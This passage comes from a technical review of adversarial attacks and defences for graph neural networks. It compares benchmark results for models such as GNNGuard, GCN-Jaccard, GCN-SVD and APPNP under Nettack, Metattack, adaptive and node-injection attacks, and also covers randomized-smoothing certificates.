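| GPR-GNN | 81.8 | 48.3 | 70.7 | 35.3 |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2 | 54.7 | 74.6 | 59.7 |
| H2GCN | 83.9 | 57.8 | 75.3 | 54.3 |
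| FAGCN | 81.6 | 60.1 | 74.0 | 53.2 |
| APPNP | 72.9 | 62.6 | 69.6 | 49.7 |
| CPGNN | 80.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 68.1 |
| GNNGuard | 80.2 | 74.2 | 72.6 | 68.1 |
| GCN-SVD | 76.6 | 47.8 | 66.9 | 51.2 |
| GraphSAGE-SVD | 77.5 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 69.1 |
| Network without edges | 64.6 | 64.6 | 67.7 | 67.7 |

All six models beat the GCN on Cora. On Citeseer, APPNP did no better than the GCN and GPR-GNN did 14 points worse. CPGNN was the only one of the six to beat the network without edges on either graph, and GNNGuard, which lacks the design, matched it. The GCN's 32% on Cora is unusually low, so comparisons with it may overstate the design's benefit. Under Metattack with the same budget, Jin and colleagues' GCN kept 49% and Zhan and Pei's kept 56%.

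On FB100 and Snap Patents, the models had less accuracy to lose to the attack. The GCN lost less than three points on each. GAT had the largest loss, 11 points on FB100, and GPR-GNN lost five on Snap Patents.

APPNP lost 20 points on Citeseer when the attacker changed edges before training, which is surprising for a model that puts 90% of the weight on a node's own features. When the attacker changed the same edges after training, APPNP lost 0.1 points, so the damage must have come through the weights learned from the poisoned graph. Theorem 3 does not cover this effect because it holds the trained weights fixed.

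Other models also lost little accuracy when Metattack changed the graph after training. Most lost less than two points, and models with the design were not clearly more robust than models without it. This is to be expected, since Metattack mostly changes edges around training nodes. The result is therefore little evidence of how robust these models are to untargeted evasion, and an attack designed for untargeted evasion does far more damage.

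### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

A model that withstands Nettack may still fail against another attack. A robustness certificate guarantees, usually with a stated probability, that no change up to a certain size can alter a prediction.

Zhu and colleagues obtained certificates by randomized smoothing. They made random copies of the graph, deleting each edge with probability 0.4 and adding each missing edge with probability 0.001. The base model classifies a node in every copy, and the smoothed model returns the most common class. They used 1,000 copies to find that class and a million more to estimate how often it occurs. The resulting guarantees hold with 99% probability.

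A guarantee is possible because changing one edge only changes how often each random copy occurs. If an attacker adds an edge, its probability of appearing in a copy rises from 0.001 to 0.6, since the deletion step leaves it in place 60% of the time. Copies that contain the edge thus become 600 times as common. The guarantee must hold even if every copy in which the model gives the minority answer contains that edge. With two classes, the majority answer is therefore guaranteed not to change only if the model gives the minority answer in fewer than one in 1,200 copies of the original graph.

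The researchers summarise the certificates with accumulated certification (AC), a measure from *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020). For each combination of additions and deletions, they compute the fraction of test nodes that the smoothed model classifies correctly and certifies against that many changes. AC is the sum of these fractions, excluding the case of no changes.

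They also ran a scheme that only adds random edges. Certifying a node against a second false edge under this scheme would require showing that the minority answer occurs in fewer than one in two million copies, which a million samples cannot establish. The AC is therefore the fraction of nodes that are classified correctly and certified against one added edge, shown in the third column.

| Model | Cora, AC | Cora, certified against one addition | FB100, AC | Snap Patents, AC |
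|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.40 | 0.13 | 5.19 | 0.32 |
| GAT | 1.61 | 0.19 | 4.30 | 0.28 |
| CPGNN | 1.87 | 0.17 | 6.80 | 1.45 |
| GraphSAGE | 2.16 | 0.28 | 6.98 | 0.70 |
| H2GCN | 3.96 | 0.42 | 8.12 | 1.44 |
| FAGCN | 4.30 | 0.43 | 7.45 | 1.41 |
| GPR-GNN | 4.42 | 0.43 | 5.81 | 0.52 |
| APPNP | 10.11 | 0.69 | 8.90 | 3.54 |

On these three graphs and on Citeseer, every model with the design has a higher AC than the GCN and GAT. The accuracies under attack are less consistent. The higher AC comes mainly from tolerance of added edges. In a third scheme, which only deletes edges, the GCN scored 5.39 on Cora, H2GCN 5.44 and GraphSAGE 5.07.

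However, the models rank very differently by certificate than under attack. GPR-GNN has the second-highest AC on Cora, yet it barely beat the GCN under Nettack. CPGNN has the lowest AC of the six models on Cora, but it was one of the most robust under both attacks. Zhu and colleagues point out that the certificates cover much smaller changes than the attacks make, and that they apply to the smoothed model, whereas the attacks targeted the base model. The lack of a certificate also doesn't prove that a harmful change exists.

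The random copies also differ a lot between graphs. On Cora, a node in a typical copy keeps about 2.4 of its original neighbours and gains 2.5 random ones, so a model needs to cope with about half of a node's neighbours being random to get a high AC. On FB100, a node keeps about 46 original neighbours and gains only 2. This probably explains why the GCN has a much higher AC on FB100 than on Cora, even though Nettack, which had a far larger budget on FB100, reduced the GCN's accuracy there to zero.

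The predictions of the network without edges never change with the graph, so every node it classifies correctly can be certified. Zhu and colleagues do not report certificates for this network, but its accuracy implies a value of about 0.65 in the third column, higher than every GNN in the table except APPNP.

### Attacks computed on the model itself

Nettack and Metattack both compute their changes on a surrogate model, and Zhu and colleagues applied the same changes to every model in this benchmark. Edges chosen to fool a GCN may work less well against a model that works differently, so part of the apparent robustness could be due to poor transfer. The certificates partly address this weakness because they cover every possible change, but only up to one or two added edges.

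An adaptive attack is a more direct test because it uses the gradients of the model being attacked. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) ran such attacks on several models, including GPR-GNN and APPNP, in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*. They used evasion attacks and kept the validation and test nodes out of the training graph, so that a model could not appear robust by memorising predictions for nodes it had seen.

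The table gives their results for ordinarily trained models under an adaptive version of PR-BCD whose budget is 25% of the edges around the targeted nodes. WikiCS is a graph of Wikipedia articles, and the last row is for a synthetic heterophilous graph.

| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | GPR-GNN, clean | GPR-GNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.0 | 38.0 | 74.2 | 45.9 |
| Cora | 79.9 | 44.1 | 81.8 | 52.0 |
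| Pubmed | 77.4 | 39.3 | 78.8 | 42.7 |
| WikiCS | 75.1 | 30.2 | 72.8 | 50.0 |
| Squirrel | 41.9 | 6.9 | 40.4 | 15.3 |
| Synthetic | 62.0 | 47.1 | 85.9 | 55.6 |

GPR-GNN stayed ahead of the GCN on every graph, so poor transfer doesn't fully explain its advantage. On the three citation networks the lead was only 3 to 8 points, and the standard error on Citeseer was nearly 5. On the synthetic graph, GPR-GNN started 24 points ahead and lost twice as much accuracy as the GCN. The Squirrel figures are hard to interpret because the graph contains the duplicate nodes described earlier.

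APPNP's advantage over the GCN nearly disappeared under the same attack. On Citeseer it kept 40.2% accuracy, 2 points more than the GCN, whereas it had led by 36 points in Zhu and colleagues' targeted experiment. The two studies differ in many ways, including the type of attack, so the adaptive attack may not be the main reason, and the ego weight is a likelier one. Gosch and colleagues' APPNP was as accurate as the GCN on clean data, which suggests that it relied on the edges about as much as the GCN did. If so, the large gains in Zhu and colleagues' 2022 experiment came from setting the ego weight, α, to 0.9, and APPNP offers little protection with a more typical weight.

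Gosch and colleagues also report certificates on Citeseer, using heavier random noise. The GCN was correct and certified against three added edges for 1.7% of nodes, APPNP for 33% and GPR-GNN for 44%. APPNP therefore has a large lead over the GCN in certificates but almost none under an adaptive attack. The random noise partly explains this difference. Adding each missing edge with probability 0.01 gives each node in a 2,000-node graph about 20 random neighbours, and the smoothed GCN's accuracy fell to 38% before any attack.

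The design looks more useful when training rewards its use. Gosch and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the model learns from graphs that an attack keeps altering. They tested its effect on Citeseer at the 25% budget, using a version of PR-BCD that limits the number of edges changed at each node to half the node's number of neighbours. Adversarial training raised the GCN's accuracy from 45% to 56% and GPR-GNN's from 51% to 70%, with no loss on clean data. GPR-GNN can adjust how much weight each distance gets, including distance zero (the node itself), while the GCN's averaging is fixed.

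The same paper shows a limit to this flexibility on a small social network. When the training attack could rewire neighbourhoods with no per-node cap, GPR-GNN learned to ignore the graph almost entirely, which made it very robust but not much use as a GNN.

More recent evidence on adaptive attacks is limited. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, which includes GraphSAGE among its victim models, found only marginal differences between PR-BCD attacks computed on the victim and those computed on a fixed surrogate. If this holds for the other architectures, poor transfer may be a smaller problem than it appears. But the benchmark deliberately leaves out attacks built to get around a particular defence's mechanism.

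A heavier ego weight also exposes the model more to an attacker who can change features. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) developed such an attack and tested it on a two-layer GCN, including on three heterophilous graphs, but left H2GCN and GPR-GNN to future work.

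## Defences that remove edges between dissimilar nodes

Attacks on homophilous graphs mostly join nodes of different classes, and such nodes usually have different features too. Several defences therefore remove or down-weight edges between dissimilar nodes.

### GCN-Jaccard

Wu and colleagues first tried a more general defence, in which the model learns how much weight to give each edge. After they attacked a node in Cora with Nettack, a GCN misclassified it with a confidence of 0.998. When they retrained the GCN with adjustable edge weights, it classified the node correctly with a confidence of 0.912. It had learned low weights for most of the edges between nodes with no words in common. The attack had added all of those edges in this node's neighbourhood, so Wu and colleagues concluded that they could delete them without learning weights.

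The GCN-Jaccard defence makes one pass over the graph before training. For each edge, it computes the Jaccard similarity of the two papers the edge connects (the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in either). It then removes the lowest-scoring edges and trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. In the experiments, it removed only edges with a score of zero.

Suppose the target paper contains 20 words. A genuine neighbour has 18 words and shares five of them with the target, so their Jaccard similarity is J = 5/(20 + 18 − 5) = 0.15 and the filter keeps the edge. An attacker then connects the target to a paper with 15 words, none of which it shares, so J = 0/35 = 0 and the filter removes the edge. If the two papers had shared a single word, J would have been 1/34, or 0.03, and the filter would have kept the false edge. A threshold of 0.05 would remove it,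 but would also remove genuine edges between papers with few words in common.

Even a threshold of zero excludes many possible edges. If papers drew 20 words each at random from Cora's vocabulary of 1,433, about three quarters of all pairs would have no words in common. The real share is probably lower because some words are much more common than others.

Wu and colleagues tested the filter on 40 targets per graph. Nettack left 2.5% of them correctly classified on both Cora and Citeseer, and the filter raised this to 60% on Cora and 77.5% on Citeseer. Accuracy on the clean graphs changed by at most 0.2 points, although they excluded training runs with unusually low accuracy. The filter cannot restore edges that an attacker has deleted, but this is a minor weakness because attacks mostly add edges.

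### GNNGuard

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, moved the comparison of nodes into the GNN itself. Their method recalculates edge weights at every layer using the nodes' current representations, and it can be added to most GNNs.

At each layer, GNNGuard first computes the cosine similarity s_uv between a node u and each neighbour v. It then divides up the weight in u's neighbourhood:

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}}\cdot\frac{N_u}{N_u+1},\qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{N_u+1}.$$

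The sum runs over u's neighbours, and N_u is the number of neighbours with nonzero similarity to u. Suppose a node has three genuine neighbours with similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, and one false neighbour with a similarity of 0.05. A plain average would give the node and each neighbour a weight of 0.20. GNNGuard also gives the node 0.20, but it gives the genuine neighbours 0.32, 0.21 and 0.21, and the false one 0.05.

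GNNGuard then prunes edges. Each edge has two weights, α_uv and α_vu, because its two ends have different neighbourhoods. GNNGuard combines them with learned coefficients, applies a function σ to get a score, and sets the edge's weight to zero if the score is below 0.5. The formula in the paper seems to have a gap. Both weights contain the same factor, s_uv, which measures how similar the two nodes are. If σ is the usual logistic function, this factor cannot change whether the score is below 0.5, so the decision depends on the rest of the two neighbourhoods instead of on the nodes' similarity. Adding a constant term inside σ would fix this.

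Finally, GNNGuard blends each layer's weights with those of the layer before, because large changes in the graph between layers can make training unstable. In tests on ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation network, a GCN correctly classified 23.5% of Nettack's targets without a defence and 42.5% with full GNNGuard. Accuracy on these targets fell to 40.5% without the blending and to 35% without the pruning.

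Zhang and Zitnik also examined a single paper about computer networks. Nettack added four false citations between it and papers on artificial intelligence, and a GNN retrained on the altered graph classified it as an artificial intelligence paper. A GNN trained on the same graph with GNNGuard classified it correctly, with a confidence of 0.489, compared with 0.536 before the attack.

### Pro-GNN and GCN-SVD

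Jin and colleagues point out that a filter applied before training can remove normal edges by mistake, because it gets no feedback from the model. Pro-GNN, introduced in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), learns a new graph and the GNN's weights together. It assumes that a clean graph is sparse, that neighbours have similar features, and that the adjacency matrix has low rank, which roughly means that a few connection patterns account for most of the edges.

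*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) sets out the procedure as the published code implements it. Pro-GNN starts with a copy S of the adjacency matrix A and trains a GCN on S. At regular intervals during training, it also updates S:

1. It takes a gradient step on S that reduces the GCN's training loss plus two penalties,

$$\beta_1\lVert S-A\rVert_F^2 + \frac{\beta_2}{2}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\lVert\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert^2.$$

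The first penalty keeps S close to the original graph. The second penalises each edge according to how much the features of its two nodes differ after scaling by degree.

2. It computes the singular values of S, which measure the strength of its connection patterns, and subtracts a constant from each, stopping at zero. With a constant of 1, singular values of 10, 3 and 0.5 become 9, 2 and 0, so the weakest pattern disappears.

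3. It shrinks every entry of S towards zero by another constant, which removes weak edges.

4. It limits all entries to the range from 0 to 1.

Like the Jaccard filter, the feature penalty removes edges between dissimilar nodes, but it does so gradually, and the training loss can counteract it if an edge helps classification. Unlike a filter, Pro-GNN can also add edges, so in principle it could restore some that an attacker deleted. But the learned adjacency matrix S has an entry for every pair of nodes, about 6 million for Cora and 389 million for Pubmed.

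GCN-SVD relies only on low-rank approximation. Without using node features, it keeps the largest singular values of the adjacency matrix and sets the others to zero, then trains a GCN on the result. The reasoning is that nodes in the same community have similar connections, which a few patterns can describe, but a false edge between two communities doesn't fit those patterns.

A small example suggests that this reasoning is incomplete. In a graph with two groups of ten nodes, every node is linked to itself and to all the others in its group, and one false edge links a target node to a node in the other group. Keeping two singular values reduces the false edge's entry from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the genuine entries close to 1, but it also gives the target an entry of 0.09 for each of the other nine nodes in the wrong group. Together with the 0.19, these entries add up to about 1, so the wrong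 group has as much influence on the target's average as before.

In real, sparse graphs, GCN-SVD probably helps for another reason. A few singular values cannot reproduce the edges of most low-degree nodes, so the matrix entries for those edges become small, and each node's own features dominate once the method adds self-loops. This would fit the previous section's comparison, where the version of GCN-SVD with heavier self-loops was much more robust on Citeseer.

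The table shows the percentage of nodes that a GCN classified correctly with each of three such defences in Zhang and Zitnik's experiments. The Nettack columns cover 40 targets, and the Metattack budget was 20% of the edges.

| Defence | Cora, Nettack on the target's edges | Cora, Nettack on its neighbours' edges | Cora, Metattack | Citeseer, Nettack on the target's edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.0 | 57.8 | 17.5 |
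| GCN-Jaccard | 52.5 | 52.0 | 68.4 | 43.5 |
| GCN-SVD | 47.5 | 42.5 | 67.8 | 61.5 |
| GNNGuard | 70.5 | 66.5 | 71.4 | 72.0 |

GNNGuard came first in every column, and in the same paper it lowered the GCN's clean accuracy on Cora by only 0.9 points. In Zhu and colleagues' targeted experiment, the drop on clean Cora was five to six points. The attackers in these experiments did not know about the defences, and an attacker who does can choose gambit nodes with features similar to the target's.

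### When genuine neighbours are unlike

A similarity filter works only if genuine edges tend to join more similar nodes than false edges do. Suppose a target node has eight genuine neighbours and two false ones, and half of each group falls below the similarity threshold. The filter leaves four genuine neighbours and one false one, so false edges still make up 20% of the neighbourhood. The node's representation is also noisier because it averages over fewer neighbours.

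The extreme case is the graph from earlier sections in which two classes link only to each other. If the features indicate the class, the filter removes every genuine edge, because each one joins dissimilar nodes. By Theorem 2, the harmful edges, at least between well-connected nodes, are those within a class, and the filter keeps them because their ends are similar. A model trained on the filtered graph would still withstand the attack, because the false neighbour's features now indicate the right class. But it would have almost no edges to learn from, and in a graph like this the edges are very informative.

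A similarity filter removes edges based on node features rather than labels, so low homophily alone doesn't prove that the filter will fail. It did fail on FB100, where GNNGuard had 0.56% accuracy under Nettack in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark.

Zhang and Zitnik anticipated the problem and, for such graphs, had GNNGuard compare nodes by their graphlet degree vectors, which count the small patterns of edges around each node. They tested this on synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes, built by attaching small house-shaped groups to a cycle. The nodes had no features, and a node's class was its structural role, such as its position in a house. Under Nettack, GNNGuard raised a GCN's accuracy from 38.5% to 71.5%, compared with 83.4% on the clean graph.

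The experiment shows that GNNGuard can work with another measure of similarity. But the measure captured structural roles, which were also the classes, and a defender could not rely on such a match in a real graph. An attacker who changes edges also changes the vectors used to measure similarity.

The more recent *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) warns that existing defences may damage structure that is useful for training. It prunes edges according to how well each one withstands perturbations, rather than by similarity.

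### A large benchmark

The broadest comparison of these defences is *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, which covers 453,461 training runs on six graphs: Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed, Chameleon, Squirrel and ogbn-arxiv. It includes seven attacks, four ordinary GNNs and nine defended models. More than three quarters of the runs were used to tune the models. Many earlier studies attacked models with fixed settings, but in this benchmark tuning changed an attack's success rate by 5.2 points on average and by up to 19. On Cora and Citeseer, the tuned models were generally more vulnerable.

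For each graph except ogbn-arxiv, the experiments used five random splits of the data and three runs per split. Each run attacked 50 nodes that the model classified correctly: the ten with the most neighbours, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and ten chosen at random. The usual selection, which follows the original Nettack study, ignores degree. Budgets ranged from one to five edge changes per target.

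The attacks' success depended heavily on the target node's degree. In the poisoning experiments on the three citation networks, the attacks changed the predictions of only 5% to 28% of the highest-degree targets, even without a defence. The table gives average misclassification rates for ordinary GNNs under three of the strongest attacks, applied after training instead.

| Target's degree | Cora | Citeseer |
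|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 12 | 47% | 19% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

The decline is not perfectly smooth, and the figures for higher degrees vary a lot between models and attacks, but the overall pattern agrees with the simplified network from earlier sections. In that network, with seven classes, h = 0.8, a gambit with three neighbours and all averages recomputed, one false edge raises the attack loss by 0.80 for a target with one neighbour, 0.36 for a target with four and 0.12 for a target with 14.

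High-degree nodes are harder to disrupt with these attacks, partly because the attacker's budget of edge changes doesn't grow with degree. Five false edges outnumber the real edge of a node with one neighbour but are a minority around a node with 14 neighbours. Zhu and colleagues allowed as many changes as the target had neighbours, which removes much of this advantage. Which budget is more realistic depends on how hard it is for the attacker to add an extra edge.

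### A baseline without gradients

The researchers also designed a simple attack, L¹D-RND, which needs no surrogate model, gradients or labels. For each change, it decides at random whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, it randomly samples nodes that are not the target's neighbours and connects the target to the one with the highest degree. To remove one, it samples the target's original neighbours and disconnects the one with the largest sum of feature values across itself and its neighbours.

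On Cora, one such edge change after training made a GCN misclassify 13% of the targets, compared with 30% for Nettack. This is roughly what the theory would suggest, since about half of the changes are removals, which do little harm in a homophilous graph when the averages adjust, and the additions aren't aimed at a particular class.

L¹D-RND did much better on Squirrel, where it flipped 25% of the GCN's targets with one change and 65% with two. Nettack flipped about 2%. Nettack tends to choose gambits with few neighbours, whereas L¹D-RND chooses well-connected ones. The researchers suggest that well-connected gambits are harmful because they collect the most messages. That would be especially true in a GNN that sums neighbours' representations, and tuning could choose summing instead of averaging. The result is therefore weak evidence for the reversal in Theorem 2, which concerns averages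 and requires h well below chance, because Squirrel's h is close to chance. Squirrel also contains many duplicate nodes.

The baseline was also effective against defended models. On the citation networks, it beat all six published attacks in 26 of 30 comparisons against GRAND, a defence that trains on random variations of the graph data and penalises inconsistent predictions. A defence that looks strong against gradient-based attacks may therefore be vulnerable to much simpler ones.

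### Results for the defended models

The next table gives the misclassification rate after one edge change, averaged over the seven attacks. In each cell, the first figure is for evasion and the second for poisoning. The averages for the undefended GCN were calculated from the benchmark's individual results. RUNG down-weights or removes edges between nodes with very different features.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
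|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 26.7 / 29.4 | 25.4 / 29.9 | 30.6 / 30.3 | 38.9 / 41.6 | 36.9 / 43.8 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 20.8 / 24.0 | 19.6 / 26.7 | 28.5 / 29.0 | no result | no result |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 / 8.2 | 3.9 / 4.5 | 3.8 / 5.1 | 31.4 / 31.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| GRAND | 16.3 / 20.8 | 20.5 / 23.5 | 20.4 / 20.6 | 4.4 / 9.5 | 2.3 / 4.8 |
| RUNG | 18.6 / 18.8 | 18.6 / 19.0 | over time limit | 1.7 / 13.6 | 1.3 / 12.3 |

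On the three citation networks, GNNGuard was clearly the most robust. Its average rate rose from 5.5% with one change to 17.6% with five, while GRAND's rose from 20.3% to 40.9%. GRAND and RUNG gave moderate protection against one change, and neither was consistently better than the other on Cora and Citeseer.

In the benchmark, GCN-Jaccard helped much less than in Wu and colleagues' experiments, especially on Pubmed. The Pubmed vocabulary has only 500 words, so unrelated papers are more likely to share at least one. The benchmark's appendix also describes the filter backwards, as removing edges whose similarity exceeds the threshold. This is probably a writing error, but the same mistake in the experiment would also explain the weak results.

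An implementation error prevented the researchers from testing GCN-Jaccard on the other two graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, so they have no results to support their statement that it collapses under heterophily. GNNGuard's results on Squirrel have the same mean (31.36) and standard deviation (6.95) for evasion and poisoning. Since poisoning involves retraining the model, one of the entries is probably a copying error. If either is right, GNNGuard offered little protection on Squirrel.

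### A misclassification rate of zero

On Chameleon, GNNGuard's misclassification rate was 0.00 for every attack and budget, the best possible result on the benchmark's measure. But the researchers describe this as a collapse, explaining that GNNGuard had pruned all the edges.

The measure is the share of targets that the model misclassifies after the attack, all of which it classified correctly before. (The pseudocode counts targets that stay correct, which would make 0.00 the worst score, but the published rates generally rise with the budget, so they must count errors.) If GNNGuard removes every edge, it classifies each node only by its own features, so changing edges cannot affect the outcome. The same holds under poisoning, because the data the model uses are unchanged and retraining with a fixed random seed should produce the same model.

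GNNGuard was therefore robust on Chameleon in a literal sense, but so is any classifier that ignores edges, including one that assigns every node to the same class. The rate also says nothing about how many nodes the model classified correctly to begin with. For nodes typical of the whole graph, accuracy under attack would be

$$\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{misclassification rate}).$$

In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Squirrel, a GCN reached 61% accuracy and a network that doesn't use edges reached 37%. If one edge change per node flips 38.9% of the GCN's correct predictions, its accuracy falls to 0.61 × 0.611, or 37%, matching the network without edges. With larger attack budgets, the network without edges would be more accurate. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies, the benchmark's targets are not a random sample, and duplicate nodes inflate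 the GCN's clean accuracy. On the versions without duplicates, edges add little accuracy, so removing all of them as a defence would reduce clean accuracy only slightly.

The same problem affects how the benchmark interprets GRAND and RUNG. The main text calls RUNG the best defence on Squirrel and Chameleon because of its low rates. The appendix describes the same rates as a deterioration compared with the citation networks, apparently because higher rates, which favour the attacker, were mistaken for better defence. RUNG also reduces the weight of edges between nodes with different features, so its low evasion rates may come partly from ignoring edges, as GNNGuard's did. Its rates of 12% to 14% under poisoning suggest that it still used some edges.

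The researchers also conclude that heterophilous graphs are more resistant to attack, because defended models had low misclassification rates on them. Their results for undefended models suggest the opposite. With one edge change, the average misclassification rate was 34% on Squirrel and Chameleon and 28% on the citation networks. The defended models' rates may therefore be lower because some of these models made little use of the edges.

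## Attacks that keep neighbours' features similar

A similarity filter assesses an edge by the features of its two nodes, but the result in Theorem 1 depends on whether their labels agree. An attacker who knows about the filter can therefore look for nodes from another class whose features are similar to the target's.

The five-paper example from the first section shows how far feature similarity and label agreement can diverge. The table gives the cosine similarity between paper 3, which belongs to class A, and each paper linked to it after the attack.

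| Paper | Class | Citation | Similarity to paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | genuine | 0.55 |
| 2 | A | genuine | 0.74 |
| 4 | B | genuine | 0.94 |
| 5 | B | false | 0.83 |

The false citation scores higher than both citations within class A. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would delete the two helpful edges and keep the harmful one, and paper 3's averaged A-share would fall to 0.20. Paper 3 would be misclassified even without the attack, because the filter would leave it with only paper 4 as a neighbour. Paper 3 is atypical of its class, though. For paper 1, the same filter would keep an edge to paper 2 (0.97) and delete one to paper 5 (0).

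This conflict cannot arise in Zhu and colleagues' simplified network, where all nodes of a class have the same features. With seven classes and p = 0.5, two nodes have a similarity of 1 if they share a class and 0.30 if they don't. Any threshold between these values would remove every edge between classes and no others. The filter's weakness comes from variation in real features, which the theory leaves out.

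### Attacks designed for each defence

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* surveyed 49 published defences, chose seven that cover the main strategies, and designed adaptive attacks against each. Five appeared in the previous section: GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard and GRAND. The other two are RGCN, which represents nodes as probability distributions and gives less weight to uncertain features, and Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median.

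The attacker in these experiments knows the data, the model and the defence. A first version of the attack on GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour, since the attack only had to ignore edges that the filter would delete. Adapting the attack to GCN-SVD took about three days. Gradients through the defence's low-rank step are unstable, so the researchers replaced that step with an estimate of how much of each new edge would survive it. For defences with hard thresholds, they often switched the threshold off while searching for edges, so that every possible edge had a usable gradient. They always tested the resulting graph on the complete defence.

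They ran the attacks on Cora and Citeseer, before and after training, against the whole test set and individual targets. For comparison, they computed attacks on an ordinary GCN and applied the same changes to the defended models, which is how most earlier studies had tested defences. They tuned the defences and the undefended GCN for robustness, so poor default settings don't explain the results.

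They summarised robustness to attacks on the whole test set by plotting accuracy against budget and measuring the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. They stopped measuring where the two meet, because beyond that point discarding the graph would be better. This avoids the problem with GNNGuard's perfect score on Chameleon, since a defence that ignored all edges would score about zero on this measure. For attacks on individual targets, they used the whole area under the curve.

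Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average compared with the transferred attacks, and the reduction was statistically significant in 85% of cases. A 40% smaller area doesn't mean 40% lower accuracy, particularly when the measure counts only accuracy above that of a network without edges. Under attacks on the whole test set, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GCN-SVD fell below 24% accuracy on Cora when the attacker changed 2% of the edges. GRAND did fairly well on Citeseer but less well on Cora.

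An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, since a better attack may exist. The researchers point out that attacks on the plain GCN have been refined for years, while most of their attacks on the defences were new. The comparison therefore probably overstates how robust the defences are relative to the GCN.

They also tried a similarity filter on ogbn-arxiv, which has about 169,000 papers. They used cosine similarity because the dataset's features are continuous. The filter gave some protection against a transferred attack, but under an adaptive attack it did slightly worse than the undefended GCN. This test used a single random seed.

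### Which edges get past the defences

For all the pairs changed by the strongest attacks, the researchers recorded how often the two nodes shared a class and how similar their features were, but they published the results only as charts.

The node pairs changed by attacks on GCN-Jaccard had matching labels about as often as those changed by attacks on the undefended GCN. The only difference in features was that the two nodes now had to share at least one word, because the filter's threshold was again zero. Many papers from other classes meet that condition, and the attacker could still choose harmful ones among them.

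This result fits Theorem 1. The filter changed which features the attacker could use, but successful attacks still joined nodes of different classes about as often as before. The result also shows that a threshold of zero is a poor test of whether two nodes share a class.

GNNGuard is stricter. Its published code, which differs from the formulas in Zhang and Zitnik's paper, removes edges with a cosine similarity below 0.1. In the first layer, two papers with 20 words each would need to share at least two words to keep their edge. Since GNNGuard also weights the remaining edges by similarity, an attacker has a reason to choose pairs with similarity well above the threshold. The changed pairs in attacks on GNNGuard had very similar features. They also shared a class more often than in attacks on the GCN, as did the pairs in attacks on GCN-SVD and Soft-Median-GDC. The researchers take this as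 a sign that these defences filter out some edges between classes.

Deleted edges could also explain the higher averages. The charts pool added and deleted edges, and attacks on GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC made the most deletions. A genuine edge usually joins two similar nodes of the same class, so more deletions would raise both averages even if the added edges had not changed. Separate figures for additions would show how far GNNGuard forces an attacker towards nodes of the target's own class.

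The attacks on GCN-SVD also differed by connecting nodes with very high degrees. Nettack and similar attacks tend to choose gambits with few neighbours, but GCN-SVD's low-rank step mostly removes edges between low-degree nodes. The best degree for a gambit therefore depends on the defence as well as the graph.

### Why injected nodes stand out

All the attacks so far rewire existing nodes. In an injection attack, the attacker instead adds new nodes, chooses their features and connects them to the graph. Injection is often more realistic, because creating an account on a social network is easier than changing the connections between other people's accounts. The usual budget limits the number of new nodes and the number of edges each may have. Feature values must stay within the range found in the original graph.

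An injected node generally has no true class, so label agreement is undefined for its edges and Theorem 1 doesn't apply directly. The mechanism is similar, though, because the injected node's features give the target node evidence for a wrong class.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* that, for a linear network, the best injection attack does at least as much harm as the best rewiring attack with the same budget. Where a rewiring attack adds an edge between a target and another node, an injection attack can instead connect a new node to both and choose its features so that the effect on the target is the same. It can then adjust those features to do more damage. However, the comparison counts an injected node as one change, even though that node may bring several edges.

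In their analysis, each adjustment to the new node that increases the damage also makes it less similar to the target, or at least no more similar. Rewiring is more limited because it has to use existing nodes, and even a paper on another topic contains some ordinary vocabulary. An injected paper can consist entirely of whatever words harm the target most.

To measure the disturbance, Chen and colleagues compare a node's features with the combined features of its neighbours:

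$$s_u = \cos\left(x_u,\ \sum_{v\in N(u)}\frac{x_v}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\right).$$

They call this node-centred homophily, but it uses only features because the attacker doesn't know all the labels. In their charts, injection created a separate group of nodes with unusually low homophily, while rewiring barely changed the distribution.

A filter can exploit that difference. With GNNGuard, injection did almost no damage, while rewiring still caused some misclassifications. Chen and colleagues also prove that a suitable filter makes injection no more harmful than rewiring, but the proof gives little information about the size of the gap. It assumes that all nodes in a class have identical features, in which case the filter also removes the false edges that rewiring adds between classes, and both attacks could be equally harmless. The experiments are better evidence that injected nodes are easier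 to filter out.

### Rewarding similarity

Chen and colleagues then asked whether injection could avoid leaving this trace. They define an attack as unnoticeable if the distribution of node-centred homophily in the attacked graph stays within a set distance of the original distribution. Enforcing this as a strict rule does not work well, because an ordinary injection attack makes its nodes so dissimilar that the rule would delete every new edge. They therefore add a term to the attacker's objective:

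$$\max_{G'}\ \mathcal{L}(G') + \frac{\beta}{|V_{\text{inj}}|}\sum_{u\in V_{\text{inj}}} s_u.$$

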